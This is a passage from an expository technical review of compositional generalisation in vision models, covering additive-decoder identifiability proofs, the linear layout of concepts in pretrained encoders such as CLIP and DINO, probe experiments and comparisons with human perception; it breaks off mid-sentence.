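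*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that the networks did not explain some of what people do with simple geometric figures. One possible explanation it suggests is that people can draw the shapes, or imagine drawing them, whereas the networks only learned to process finished images. This fits the drawing experiment of Tiedemann and colleagues, but nobody has shown that drawing accounts for the difference.

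A decisive experiment would give both kinds of model the same photographs that people see, and test them on new arrangements of parts that the general-purpose features can't tell apart. Lee and DiCarlo published their measurements partly so that others could try structured models on them. The obstacle is getting reliable relations out of pixels, a problem that Lee, Webb and colleagues avoided.

### One example after a lifetime of seeing

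These adults had decades of experience with edges, shadows, rotating objects and moving lamps, so they were not learning from one example alone. The experiments show the effects of that experience. The Korean readers recognised letters farther from the centre of gaze. Within a few hundred trials, Bart and Hegdé's volunteers got better at recognising objects despite a change in lighting. Many of Dekker's participants were inclined towards a grid before the task began.

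The claim that people learn an object from one picture means that a visual system that is already very good needs only one picture to learn a new label. It isn't evidence that people learn to see from fewer images than machines do. Children do manage with several orders of magnitude fewer labelled examples than networks, as Han and colleagues point out, but they may also learn from everything else they see, most of which is unlabelled. Lee and DiCarlo's models had earlier training too, because their encoders had learned from a large collection of labelled photographs before the first trial. Comparing such a model with an adult is fairer than comparing an untrained network with an adult, though the model and the adult have learned from very different experience in almost every respect.

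Inventing objects only partly solves the problem of prior experience. A computer-generated blob is new as a whole, but it has corners, bulges and shading that the viewer has seen many thousands of times. Adults have also already seen blue cubes, so an experimenter has to withhold something arbitrary, such as which place on a screen a blue circle stands for. Researchers can, however, choose every image a network receives.

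## Proofs of when unseen combinations can be inferred

When researchers control both the training images and the rule that turns scenes into images, they can prove what a learner could infer about combinations it has never seen. Several groups have published such proofs since 2023. All of them rely on extra assumptions, because the training images alone never determine what an unseen combination looks like.

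### Two worlds that agree on every training picture

Suppose the training pictures show camels on sand, camels on snow and penguins on snow. The table gives the brightness of one pixel, from 0 to 100, in two imaginary worlds.

| Scene | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Camel on sand | 10 | 10 |
| Camel on snow | 70 | 70 |
| Penguin on snow | 90 | 90 |
| Penguin on sand (never seen) | 30 | 80 |

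In World A, the pixel's brightness is 10, plus 20 if the animal is a penguin and 60 if the ground is snow. World B follows the same rule but adds another 50 when a penguin stands on sand, perhaps because penguins there grow pale feathers. More pictures of the three seen scenes would not help the learner tell the two worlds apart, because the worlds differ only in the unseen scene. This affects recognition as well as drawing, since a learner that expects a brightness of 30 may not recognise a penguin on sand when the pixel's brightness is 80.

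Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues give a general requirement for compositional generalisation. Any two image-making processes that the learner considers possible must agree on every unseen combination if they agree on every seen one. The set of all smooth, reversible processes is far too large to meet this condition, so every proof starts by ruling most of them out.

A learner could, for example, assume that the animal and the ground make separate contributions that add up. From the camel pictures, it would infer that snow adds 60, so it would predict 90 − 60 = 30 for a penguin on sand. That is correct in World A but badly wrong in World B, and the training pictures would never reveal the mistake. Even with this assumption, a learner that saw only camels on sand and penguins on snow, as in the earlier shortcut example, could not tell how much of the difference of 80 came from the animal.

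The learner also has to discover what the slots are. Suppose each picture shows two balls at different heights. A model could store the two heights, or their average and difference. Either code is enough to redraw every training picture perfectly, but only the first has one slot per ball. A full proof therefore has to show that a model finds the true slots in the scenes it has seen, and that its slots remain correct for unseen combinations.

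### Generators that add

The process f that turns slots into an image is the *generator*. The broadest form for which there is a proof comes from Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K) + Σ c_α z^α, where each z^α multiplies at most n numbers

- f(z) is the image, a list of pixel values.
- K is the number of slots, and z₁ to z_K are their contents. A ball's slot might hold its height and its size.
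- f₁ to f_K each draw one slot's contribution to the whole image. They can be as complicated as one likes.
- z^α is a product of numbers from different slots, such as the strength of a lamp times the paleness of a wall.
- c_α holds one fixed weight per pixel, which sets how strongly that product affects the pixel.

If n is 1, no product can contain numbers from two slots, so the last sum drops out and the generator is *additive*. In calculus terms, the mixed second derivatives between slots are zero:

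∂²f / ∂z_k ∂z_l = 0 for any two different slots k and l

Additivity means that the effect of changing one slot does not depend on what is in another. In World A, swapping a camel for a penguin adds 20 on both snow and sand. In World B, it adds 20 on snow but 70 on sand, so World B is not additive.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved both parts for additive generators. If a model has an additive decoder and reproduces every training image exactly, then, under some further conditions, each of its slots matches exactly one true slot, and its decoder correctly draws every combination of slot values that each appeared in training, even if they never appeared together.

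The main condition is that the image must depend on the slots in a complex enough way. If every pixel's brightness were a weighted sum of the two balls' heights, a decoder could draw the image equally well from their average and difference, so there would be no reason to prefer the heights. Images of moving balls avoid this problem because a ball moving upwards darkens some pixels and brightens others. Lachapelle and colleagues checked numerically that images of two moving balls meet the condition.

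The training scenes must also form one connected region. If one of the balls appeared only near the bottom or near the top, never in between, the model could represent it in slot 1 for the low scenes and in slot 2 for the high ones, and no training picture would reveal the switch. The seen values must also fill solid regions rather than isolated points, which strictly speaking excludes the toy grid of four colours and four shapes.

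To test the theorem, Lachapelle and colleagues trained models with additive and ordinary decoders on small pictures of two balls that were never both in the upper half. Only the additive decoder could draw both balls there. On the withheld scenes, the additive models averaged 89.5 out of 100 for how well their learned numbers tracked the balls' true heights, compared with 73.7 for the ordinary models. A few runs with unlucky random starts lowered the additive average.

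Two decoders can both separate the balls into slots perfectly on the training pictures and still render the withheld ones differently, unless something restricts how they combine slots. Lachapelle and colleagues also point out that some recombinations make no sense. For example, if one picture has ball 1 on the left and ball 2 on the right, and another has them swapped, the recombinations include both balls in the same place.

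### Overlap, shadow and colour

An additive generator cannot draw one object in front of another. Suppose a pixel on a red ball has a red value of 100, and a blue ball moves in front of it. The pixel's true red value drops to 0, but the red ball has not moved, so its slot still contributes 100 and the sum comes out purple. The product terms help little, because a pixel switches abruptly when an edge passes over it, while products of a few numbers change smoothly. If the blue ball hides the red one completely, scenes with the red ball in slightly different positions produce the same image, so no perceiver can recover its position.

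Shadows are easier when they dim a wall by a fixed fraction, because this multiplies the wall's brightness by a constant, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their results still hold after a known, reversible transformation of this kind. A shadow that bends across a second object is harder because its outline depends on the shapes of both objects. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues list complex shadows and reflections among the effects the formula may not capture.

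The blue cube does not fit the proofs well either. In the simplest rendering, the blue value of a pixel is the object's blueness times its coverage of that pixel, which is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. Because colour and shape multiply, the additive theorem does not apply. Setting n to 2 does not help, because it only allows products of individual numbers, and coverage is a more complicated function of the numbers that describe a shape. Logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but the logarithm of a completely black pixel is undefined. As they stand, the proofs suit separate objects better than properties of the same object.

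### Training the encoder on recombined scenes

In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) studied *autoencoders*, in which an encoder and a decoder learn together so that decoding the encoder's output gives back the original image. They proved that an additive decoder generalizes to unseen combinations when each pixel in the true image-generating process depends on at most one object. Perceiving these combinations also requires the encoder to generalize, which is not guaranteed because it has never processed such images.

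Their remedy is to let the decoder supply the missing pictures:

1. Encode two training images into slots.
2. Build a new set of slots by choosing each one at random from either image.
3. Decode the new set into a picture.
4. Encode that picture and penalise any difference from the slots that produced it.

With ĝ for the encoder, f̂ for the decoder and z′ for the recombined slots, the penalty is the average of

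‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

Wiedemer and colleagues call this *compositional consistency*. They proved that the encoder finds the true slots for every combination if the decoder is additive, each pixel depends on only one slot, and both this penalty and the error on the training images are exactly zero. The training set has to include every state of each object but can leave out most of the pairings.

They tested this on pictures of two coloured shapes that never overlapped. In training, the properties of the two objects varied almost together, so most pairings were missing. The model was Slot Attention, a network whose slots compete for parts of the image. Its decoder gives each slot a mask and rescales the masks so that they sum to one at every pixel. This lets one object hide another, but it also makes each mask depend on every slot, so the decoder is not additive.

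| Version of Slot Attention | Recovery of the true slots, unseen pairings | Quality of the redrawn image, unseen pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency penalty | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a fixed starting point for the slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Every version scored 0.99 out of 1 on familiar pairings. Changing the decoder alone let it draw unseen pairings correctly but made hardly any difference to the model's final output, because the encoder was the bottleneck. Random swapping may be harder to use on richer scenes, where it could produce pictures with two backgrounds or none.

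### Why parts of one concept belong together

The additive formula describes how separate concepts combine, but it does not specify which numbers belong in the same slot. A car could have one slot, or one slot for its front half and another for its back half. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) note that researchers have no agreed definition of an object. They propose that each pixel depends on at most one slot, and that no object divides into two sets of pixels that share no information. Under these conditions, they prove that a model can find the objects without labels, but the theorem assumes that every combination can occur in training, so it does not cover unseen ones.

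*Interaction Asymmetry* replaces these conditions with the more general principle that parts of one concept interact in more complicated ways than parts of different concepts do. A car can move without changing the street around it, but if its front half moved without its back half, we would no longer call it a car. Different concepts can still interact, as when a cube reflects a shiny cylinder next to it but remains a cube.

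Separate slots interact only up to order n, while any two parts that together make up a single slot have an interaction of order n + 1.

| Order n | What separate slots may do | Example | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never affect the same pixel | Shapes lying apart on a black background | Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues; Wiedemer and colleagues |
| 1 | Affect the same pixel, without changing each other's effect | Two projectors shining on one screen | Lachapelle and colleagues |
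| 2 | Also strengthen or weaken each other's effect at a steady rate | Lamp strength times the paleness of a wall | Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues |

The proofs use the principle to identify the slots. A model that put the front and back of a car in different slots would have to reproduce their complicated interaction across slots, which its decoder can't do. The principle also makes unseen combinations predictable. Suppose n is 2 and z₁ and z₂ are single numbers from different slots. The rate at which a pixel changes with z₁ can then depend on z₂ only linearly. If the rate is 3 when z₂ is 0.2 and 5 when z₂ is 0.4, it must be 10 when z₂ is 0.9, even if no training picture shows that combination.

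This also explains why the theorem needs solid regions of seen values. World B is a valid generator when n is 2, because its extra 50 comes from a product of an animal number and a ground number. We could work out the size of that product from a continuous range of scenes around the three isolated ones, but not from those three alone.

The proofs cover n up to 2. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for larger n, but they have not done the calculations, which become very tedious. Enforcing the conditions exactly is also too slow for networks of useful size, so they instead discourage interactions by penalising the decoder when several slots contribute to the same pixel. The resulting network only approximately meets the theorem's conditions.

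### Why the encoder is harder to constrain

The most successful vision models have no decoder and learn to map images directly to representations. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues concluded that it is generally infeasible for a designer to build the right preference into such an encoder.

The required structure is simple to impose on a decoder. The designer can write the network as a sum of one part per slot, or penalise its mixed second derivatives between slots. The same rule applies to every scene, including those absent from the training data.

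A small example shows what goes wrong for an encoder. Suppose an image has three pixels, a scene has two slots of one number each, and

f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁² + z₂²)

This generator is additive. In every real image, the third pixel equals the sum of the squares of the other two, so real images form a curved surface inside the space of all three-pixel images. An encoder can recover z₁ by returning the first pixel, x₁. It can also return x₁ + 7(x₃ − x₁² − x₂²), because the term in parentheses is zero for every real image. Any number could replace the 7. These encoders agree on all real images, but their derivatives differ, so a penalty on the encoder's derivatives would reject some correct encoders.

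The general theorem applies when the number of pixel values in an image is at least the cube of the number of values that describe the scene. At any given image, a correct encoder for some additive generator can then have almost any first derivatives and any second derivatives. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so the theorem covers scenes described by up to 53 values. A count of equations and unknowns in the proof's appendix suggests that the true limit is much higher, about 548 for this image size.

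One constraint remains, but it applies only along the surface of real images. To enforce it for penguins in deserts, a designer would have to know where pictures of penguins in deserts lie, and the training set contains none. A model with this information would in effect already have a decoder for those pictures.

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues also considered whether the choice of network could supply the preference. Suppose a family of encoders contains the right encoder for every additive generator, and the sum of any two members is also a member. For any whole number k, one member turns the pixels (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − x₂ᵏ, x₂), and another turns them into (−x₁ − x₂ᵏ, −x₂). Their sum is (−2x₂ᵏ, 0), so the family contains every power of a pixel value. Similar sums produce every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function, so the family is too flexible to supply a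 useful preference. The argument applies to linear probes on a fixed representation and to infinitely wide networks, but not directly to networks of fixed size.

The exception is scenes where each pixel depends on only one slot. The correct encoder then has a simpler structure, although the designer does not know in advance which pixels belong to which slot.

The difficulty for a generative model, which perceives by inverting a decoder, is finding the slots z that make f̂(z) match the picture. It can search for them step by step, starting from an encoder's guess, or train an encoder on pictures the decoder generates from recombined slots, as Wiedemer and colleagues did.

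The theorem is about what a designer can deliberately build into an encoder, so it does not prove that trained encoders fail. In the paper's experiments, encoders trained on very large image collections handled many unseen combinations. But the theorem gives a reason to expect that an encoder trained without such a collection will handle them only by luck or in an unusually simple world.

### Other assumptions, and what the proofs leave out

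Unseen combinations can also be predictable under assumptions other than limited interaction. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) assumes that concepts form a hierarchy in which each one influences only a few others. A learner that has learned how eating rice works from "chicken eating rice" can then understand "peacock eating rice", because chickens and peacocks share beaks and wings and differ in a few details such as the tail. The fewer the links in the hierarchy, the more combinations a learner can infer. This account seems closer to how people would explain the example, though a learner still has to discover the hierarchy.

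The additive and limited-interaction proofs cover some new arrangements, such as both balls high, because position is one of the values in a slot. They do not cover new kinds of object or lighting that never occurred in training, and neither does the definition of compositional generalisation they rely on. *From Comparison to Composition* gives guarantees for unseen categories without assuming a particular formula. It requires that the known categories differ enough from one another to reveal the underlying concepts, and that the concepts vary separately enough.

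Checking whether a model found the true slots requires knowing what those slots are, and nobody has a complete list of the concepts in an ordinary photograph. This mostly rules out testing on real photographs, so Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues used computer-generated animals.

Many concepts also lack clean boundaries. It is unclear whether a crowd is one slot or fifty, or where a beach stops and the background begins. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a trade-off in which dividing a scene into more slots gives a stronger guarantee but limits the decoder to fewer kinds of image. They do not show how to learn the right division from data, and their theory does not allow the number of objects to vary from picture to picture.

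The conditions are also only loosely linked to ordinary training. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that image generators recombine concepts less well when the descriptions they are trained on are coarse or incomplete. This might be because poor descriptions break the theorems' conditions on the training set, but the researchers call the connection only suggestive, since those conditions concern the true slots and not the descriptions.

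The largest gap in these proofs is probably that they don't account for the preferences networks acquire in training without anyone designing them. In Wiedemer and colleagues' experiment, the decoder moved towards using one slot per pixel, although nothing in its objective rewarded this. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues found that a more flexible decoder, without the structure their theory prescribes, handled unseen combinations almost as well as one that had it. None of these theorems predicts either result, because they give conditions that are sufficient for generalisation, and a network may well generalise without meeting them. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) instead examines what properties a model's representation must have if the model does generalise.

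## How concepts are laid out inside a vision model

A representation is a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point. Two numbers give a position on a sheet of paper, and 768 numbers give a position in a space of 768 dimensions. The proofs about generators restrict how slots turn into an image. Other proofs concern where an encoder places images in this space, and which arrangement lets a simple readout trained on some combinations of concepts work on all the others.

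### Adding a colour to a shape

Suppose an encoder turns each picture into two numbers.

| Picture | Representation |
|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) |
| Red square | (1, 4) |
| Orange circle | (3, 1) |
| Orange square (never seen) | ? |

Going from circle to square adds (0, 3), and going from red to orange adds (2, 0). If both steps also apply to the missing picture, the orange square lies at (1, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (3, 4).

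This is linear factorisation, in which each colour and each shape has its own vector u:

z(colour, shape) = u(colour) + u(shape)

With more concepts, the sum has one vector for each. Here the vectors could be (1, 0) for red, (3, 0) for orange, (0, 1) for circle and (0, 4) for square. Other choices work equally well. For example, adding (5, 5) to both colour vectors and subtracting it from both shape vectors leaves every sum unchanged, so only the differences between colours and between shapes matter. The definition comes from *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), which found this kind of structure in models trained on both images and text.

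In this layout, probes trained on the three seen pictures also work on the fourth. With enough training, a linear probe tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. For colour, that boundary lies where the first number is 2, and for shape, where the second number is 2.5. The fourth picture, at (3, 4), is on the orange side of the colour boundary and the square side of the shape boundary.

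As with the penguin on sand, the three seen pictures cannot confirm that the layout is additive. Let o be 1 for orange and 0 for red, let s be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle, and suppose the encoder actually computes

z = (1, 1) + o(2, 0) + s(0, 3) + os(−2, −3)

The last part, an *interaction term*, is zero for all three seen pictures. For the orange square it is (−2, −3), which moves the point from (3, 4) to (1, 1). The red circle is also at (1, 1), so any readout will label the orange square a red circle.

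*Stable but Hidden* (2026) describes the same problem in materials science, where researchers have measured two elements separately but never together. The remedy is to measure some samples that contain both. A few can be enough if the interaction has a limited form. In the paper's example of such a case, a six-ingredient mixture, six well-chosen samples are enough.

Suppose the interaction is milder and the orange square is at (1.5, 4). The colour probe trained on three pictures labels it red, because 1.5 is less than 2. A probe trained on all four could get every picture right by answering "orange" whenever four times the first number plus the second exceeds 9. Colour is *decodable* here, because some linear probe classifies it correctly on all combinations, but it is not *composable*, because a probe trained only on the seen combinations fails on the new one. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025)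 also use an orange square to make this distinction in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They point out that a probe may need examples of every pairing if a representation is merely decodable.

### Which combinations a learner has to see

Uselis and colleagues proved that if the layout is exactly additive, seeing each colour and each shape in two combinations is enough to build a linear classifier that is right on every other combination. With n colours and n shapes, that is 2n of the n² combinations. This comes to 8 of 16 pictures in the grid of four colours and four shapes, and 200 of 10,000 with 100 colours and 100 shapes.

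The proof works like this:

1. Average the representations of all training pictures and subtract the average from each. Because every value appears equally often, this average equals the one for the whole grid.
2. Write one equation per seen combination, such as u(red) + u(cube) = the measured point. This gives 2n equations for 2n unknown vectors. Solve them.
3. Add up the vectors for any unseen pair to predict its representation, and build a colour readout that ignores the shape vectors, and vice versa.

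Step 3 works only if colours and shapes use separate directions, so that no mixture of colour steps equals a mixture of shape steps. Uselis and colleagues expect this assumption to fail when a concept has very many values.

Step 2 contains a small slip. The proof's pattern pairs each colour with the shape of the same number and the next shape along, with the last colour wrapping round to the first shape. The equations for the same-number pairs add up to the sum of all colours and all shapes, and so do the equations for the next-along pairs, so one equation is redundant. A later paper by the same three researchers, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proves that even the complete grid gives only 2n − 1 independent equations. The theorem still holds because the colour vectors must sum to zero after step 1, which makes up for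 the missing equation.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem counts combinations per value, while its proof covers only that one pattern. Other patterns with the same counts fail. In this one, every value appears in exactly two combinations:

| | Cube | Sphere | Cone | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | | |
| Blue | seen | seen | | |
| Green | | | seen | seen |
| Yellow | | | seen | seen |

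The seen combinations in the grid fall into two blocks that share no colour and no shape. Adding any vector v to red and blue and subtracting it from cube and sphere leaves every seen sum unchanged, but it shifts the prediction for a red cone by v. Only six of the eight equations are independent, and seven are needed to predict the whole grid. One picture of a red cone would link the blocks and determine all the remaining predictions.

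Ordinary probes go wrong on such data even if the encoder is perfectly additive. Suppose one number in the representation, a, is 0 for red and blue and 2 for green and yellow, while another, b, is 0 for cubes and spheres and 6 for cones and cylinders. Every training picture is then at (0, 0) or (2, 6). The boundary that separates the two colour groups by the widest gap is 2a + 6b = 20, which depends mostly on shape. A red cone at (0, 6) scores 36, so it is misclassified as green or yellow.

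Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, give a general test for whether the seen combinations determine a new one. Write each combination as a row of zeros and ones, with one place per value. The new combination is within reach if its row is a weighted sum of the seen rows, with weights that add up to 1. Their example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, with waterbirds on land left out of training:

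waterbird on land = landbird on land − landbird on water + waterbird on water

The weights are +1, −1 and +1, so the test succeeds. It fails for the red cone in the two-block grid. Mahajan and colleagues proved that a learner can extrapolate to exactly the combinations that pass the test. Their setting is slightly different. They assume that the logarithm of an image's probability, given its attributes, is a sum of one term per attribute and a constant, which allows many different images for the same combination.

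The test also helps to interpret the experiment in which Dekker and colleagues taught people a five-by-five grid of cues. Determining an additive grid of that size takes at least 2 × 5 − 1 = 9 cues, and the nine in one row and one column are enough. The nine cues on the two diagonals split into three separate blocks, so a learner who practised those also had to assume that colour controlled one axis of the screen and shape the other. This may partly explain why people did worse after practising the diagonals, although the standard networks in that study did better after them.

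### What reliable generalisation forces on the layout

These results start from an additive layout and derive generalisation. The 2026 paper works in the other direction. It considers a frozen encoder and linear readouts, one per concept, which researchers could train on any of several admissible sets of combinations. It then defines compositional generalisation by three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: for every combination, there is some region of the space that the readouts label as that combination.
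- *Transferability*: readouts trained on any admissible set label every combination correctly.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on any two admissible sets give the same probabilities for every image. If one gives "red" a probability of 90%, so must the other.

Transferability already implies divisibility, but divisibility on its own is enough to set a minimum size for the representation.

The main theorem covers concepts with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, a standard loss that penalises low probability for the correct answer. With k concepts there are 2ᵏ combinations. The allowed training sets are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half, or all sets containing one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. For ten concepts, that is 513 or 11 of 1,024 combinations. The three requirements then force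 the representation to be a sum of one vector per concept, and the difference between the vectors for a concept's two values to be perpendicular to the corresponding difference for every other concept.

The argument is easiest to follow with the small training sets, where one picture is the only example of its colour. The widest-gap boundary always has at least one picture of each colour on the edge of the gap, so the lone picture must be there. Every combination is the lone picture in some admissible set, and stability means the boundary is the same for all these sets. So every orange picture lies on one edge of the gap and every red picture on the other, whatever the shape. Further geometry then shows that the step from red to orange is the same for circles and squares and does not affect the shape readout.

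Additivity alone does not guarantee that a probe will label unseen combinations correctly. Suppose the red circle is at (1, 1), the orange circle at (3, 1), the red square at (3, 4) and the orange square at (5, 4). This layout is additive because orange always adds (2, 0) and square always adds (2, 3), but these steps are not perpendicular. A colour probe trained on everything except the orange square labels it correctly. A probe trained on everything except the red square puts its boundary where the first coordinate is 2, so it labels the red square orange. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by solving for the concept vectors instead of training a probe in the usual way. The 2026 paper also proves the converse in its two-valued setting: if the layout is additive with perpendicular steps, ordinary training succeeds on every admissible set.

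For linear readouts to identify k concepts correctly in every combination, a model's representations need at least k numbers, however many values each concept has. For example, two numbers are too few for three two-valued concepts, because the concepts have eight combinations and three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. One of the smaller CLIP models has representations of 512 numbers, so linear readouts could not correctly read more than 512 concepts from it in all combinations. In simulations that optimised the representations directly, training with cross-entropy came close to the minimum of k numbers, while a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question needed about twice as many. The minimum is much larger if every probe must give one fixed score to all matches and another to all mismatches. Ten concepts with 100 values each then need at least 991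 numbers instead of 10.

The weakest assumption is stability, which the researchers call an idealisation. Suppose a model's readouts always choose the right label, but with 90% confidence after one training set and 95% after another. Most people would say that this model generalises, but it fails the definition because its confidence changes. Without stability, the conclusion no longer follows. The researchers construct layouts in which linear probes label every combination correctly even though sums of concept vectors fit the points poorly. The "requires" in the paper's title therefore applies only under an unusually strict definition of generalisation. A model that is nearly stable may well be nearly additive, but the researchers leave approximate stability to future work.

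The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed while readouts are retrained on many different datasets, whereas developers usually train an encoder once on a single dataset. The theorem treats an image as a list of concept values, so it does not cover binding.

### How additive are pretrained encoders?

The 2026 paper also measured the layout in three families of encoders. CLIP, from OpenAI, and SigLIP, from Google, learned to match images with text. DINO, from Meta, learned from images alone, without captions or labels. The researchers used three collections of pictures that cover every combination of their concepts:

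- dSprites: 180,000 drawings of simple shapes that vary in colour, shape, size, orientation and position.
- MPI3D: 64,800 photographs of objects in a controlled set-up, which vary in seven ways, including camera height and background colour.
- PUG-Animal: 39,168 realistic computer-generated pictures of 68 animals in 64 settings, at three sizes and with three textures.

To find the vector for "red", they averaged the representations of all the red pictures, and did the same for every other value. They then compared each picture's representation with the sum of its vectors:

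R² = 1 − (total squared error of the sums) / (total squared distance of the representations from their average)

A score of 1 means the sums reproduce every point exactly, and 0 means they do no better than the overall average. Before scoring, the researchers kept only the directions that linear probes for these concepts use and rescaled them to have equal spread, because otherwise one dominant concept can inflate the score. In one two-dimensional illustration, a representation with no information about one of its two concepts scored 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.

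The pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42. Every pretrained encoder beat the random network on each dataset. Sums of concept vectors account for roughly half of the variation among these pictures, though part of that would be captured even without training. The illustration above shows that a score near 0.5 does not guarantee that every concept is well represented. The unexplained half is spread thinly over many directions, so no small set of interactions accounts for it.

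The steps for different concepts are close to perpendicular. The size of the cosine between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones, averaged 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the random network. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, so some overlap remains. Between values of the same concept, the average was 0.53 to 0.55. The theorem does not limit this figure, and ordered values such as sizes tend to lie along a line. On dSprites, a single direction captured almost all the differences between the six sizes. Sharing a direction in this way makes it easier to pack many concepts into one representation, but it breaks the 2025 theorem's assumption that a concept's values point in independent directions.

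The pattern is weaker for everyday categories. The researchers used 3,243 pictures from ImageNet-AO, which pairs adjectives with nouns. The pictures covered 80 adjectives and 80 nouns, but many pairs were missing, so the researchers solved for the vectors instead of averaging, after checking that the available pairs gave all 159 independent equations they needed. For a large CLIP model, the average cosine was 0.07 between adjectives and nouns, 0.10 between different nouns and 0.14 between different adjectives. All three are low, so directions for different nouns were almost as separate as directions for a noun and an adjective.

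### Predicting combinations the probe has not seen

An R² score computed from all combinations measures how well the additive model fits them, not whether it predicts new ones. The analysis of the monkey recordings has the same weakness, because the model was fitted to every object it was tested on. A stricter test estimates the concept vectors from a few combinations and checks them on the rest.

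Uselis and colleagues ran this test on pretrained models in 2025, using two combinations per value, as in their theorem. On PUG-Animal, every model named the setting correctly in more than 90% of the unseen combinations. On each dataset, the best model passed 90% on at least one concept. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size, orientation and the identity of the animal. A model with an exactly additive layout would have been perfect on both concepts, but none was. On the photographs of MPI3D, for example, all the models were almost perfect on colour but did worse on shape.

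They also trained ordinary probes on growing shares of the combinations in FSprites, a set of invented shapes with 14 values for each of two concepts. The table compares the accuracy of linear probes with that of small networks with two hidden layers, for the smallest and largest shares:

| Encoder | Linear probe, 25% of combinations seen | Linear probe, 93% seen | Small network, 25% seen | Small network, 93% seen |
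|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labelled photographs | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| CLIP, large | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

If the theorem's conditions held exactly, 14% of the combinations would be enough for a perfect score. The best result with 25% is 0.70, and even with 93% no linear probe scores above 0.86. These scores may be too high, because Uselis and colleagues used the test combinations to select the best version of each model. The small networks usually beat the linear probes, most clearly on the DINO encoders, so the representation evidently contains some information that a weighted sum cannot use.

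CLIP-style models scale every representation to length one, which puts all the points on a sphere, and adding two vectors generally gives a point off the sphere. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) describes a method that maps the points onto a flat space touching the sphere, finds directions for objects and attributes there, and recombines them. To recognise blue squares without having seen any, it combines a direction for "blue" found from other blue things with a direction for "square" found from squares of other colours. The paper extends this method to models whose representations lie in other curved spaces.

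### Does additivity cause better generalisation?

The 2026 paper compared each encoder's R² with the accuracy of linear probes on unseen combinations. The probes were trained on 10% of the combinations and tested on another 10%. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher R² were more accurate, and the random network scored lowest on both measures. The trend held with training shares from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, though it flattened on dSprites and MPI3D where accuracy was already near its ceiling. It also held on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO when CLIP-style models used their own text encoders as probes, with phrases such as "a picture of a desert".

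This is a correlation across models that differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could improve both scores. Both scores also depend on the same probes, because the researchers measure additivity only in the directions that the probes use, so a poor probe may lower accuracy and R² together. The theorems give a reason to expect a causal link, since an exactly additive layout with perpendicular steps is sufficient in the two-valued case, but they give no guarantee for an encoder that scores 0.5.

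Editing a representation can show whether a model uses the directions that carry a concept, which a probe cannot. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) continued training several pretrained encoders on pictures in which each shape appeared in only two colours. The researchers then looked for one set of directions that carried shape and another that carried colour, and altered the representation along one set to see whether the model's answer changed accordingly. Encoders that passed this test more often also did better on shape and colour pairs missing from training. This is a correlation across only six kinds of encoder, however.

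In older work, measures of how well networks separated concepts did not predict later performance, but many of the networks compared had not separated the concepts.

In all the probe tests, the encoder may have already seen the combinations withheld from the probe. PUG-Animal reduces this risk for CLIP because it was released after CLIP and contains many pairings that are unlikely in web captions. Researchers can rule it out only by choosing the encoder's training images.

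## Training experiments that withhold combinations

In some experiments, researchers choose every image a network learns from, so they know which combinations it was trained on. They write a program that generates scenes by combining a few properties, such as colour, shape, size and position. They leave certain combinations out of the training images, train a network from random starting weights, and test it on those combinations.

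This design can show cause and effect. If two networks differ only in their training pictures, and one does much better on the withheld combinations, the pictures explain the difference, apart from some luck in the starting weights. The results are weaker evidence about natural scenes, because most of these pictures contain one or a few simple objects with few properties. Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *COGITAO* that a model that can't recombine familiar things in a simple, abstract world is unlikely to do so in noisier real scenes. That is plausible but not certain, since photographs offer more cues than coloured grids and give a network much more varied training.

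### Separate numbers for separate properties

Around 2020, many researchers hoped that networks would recombine properties if their representations kept them apart, with one number for shape, say, and another for size. They called such representations *disentangled*. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with autoencoders trained on black-and-white drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts. Some versions had an extra training penalty that pushed each number in the representation towards tracking a single property. The networks then had to redraw pictures from three withheld groups:

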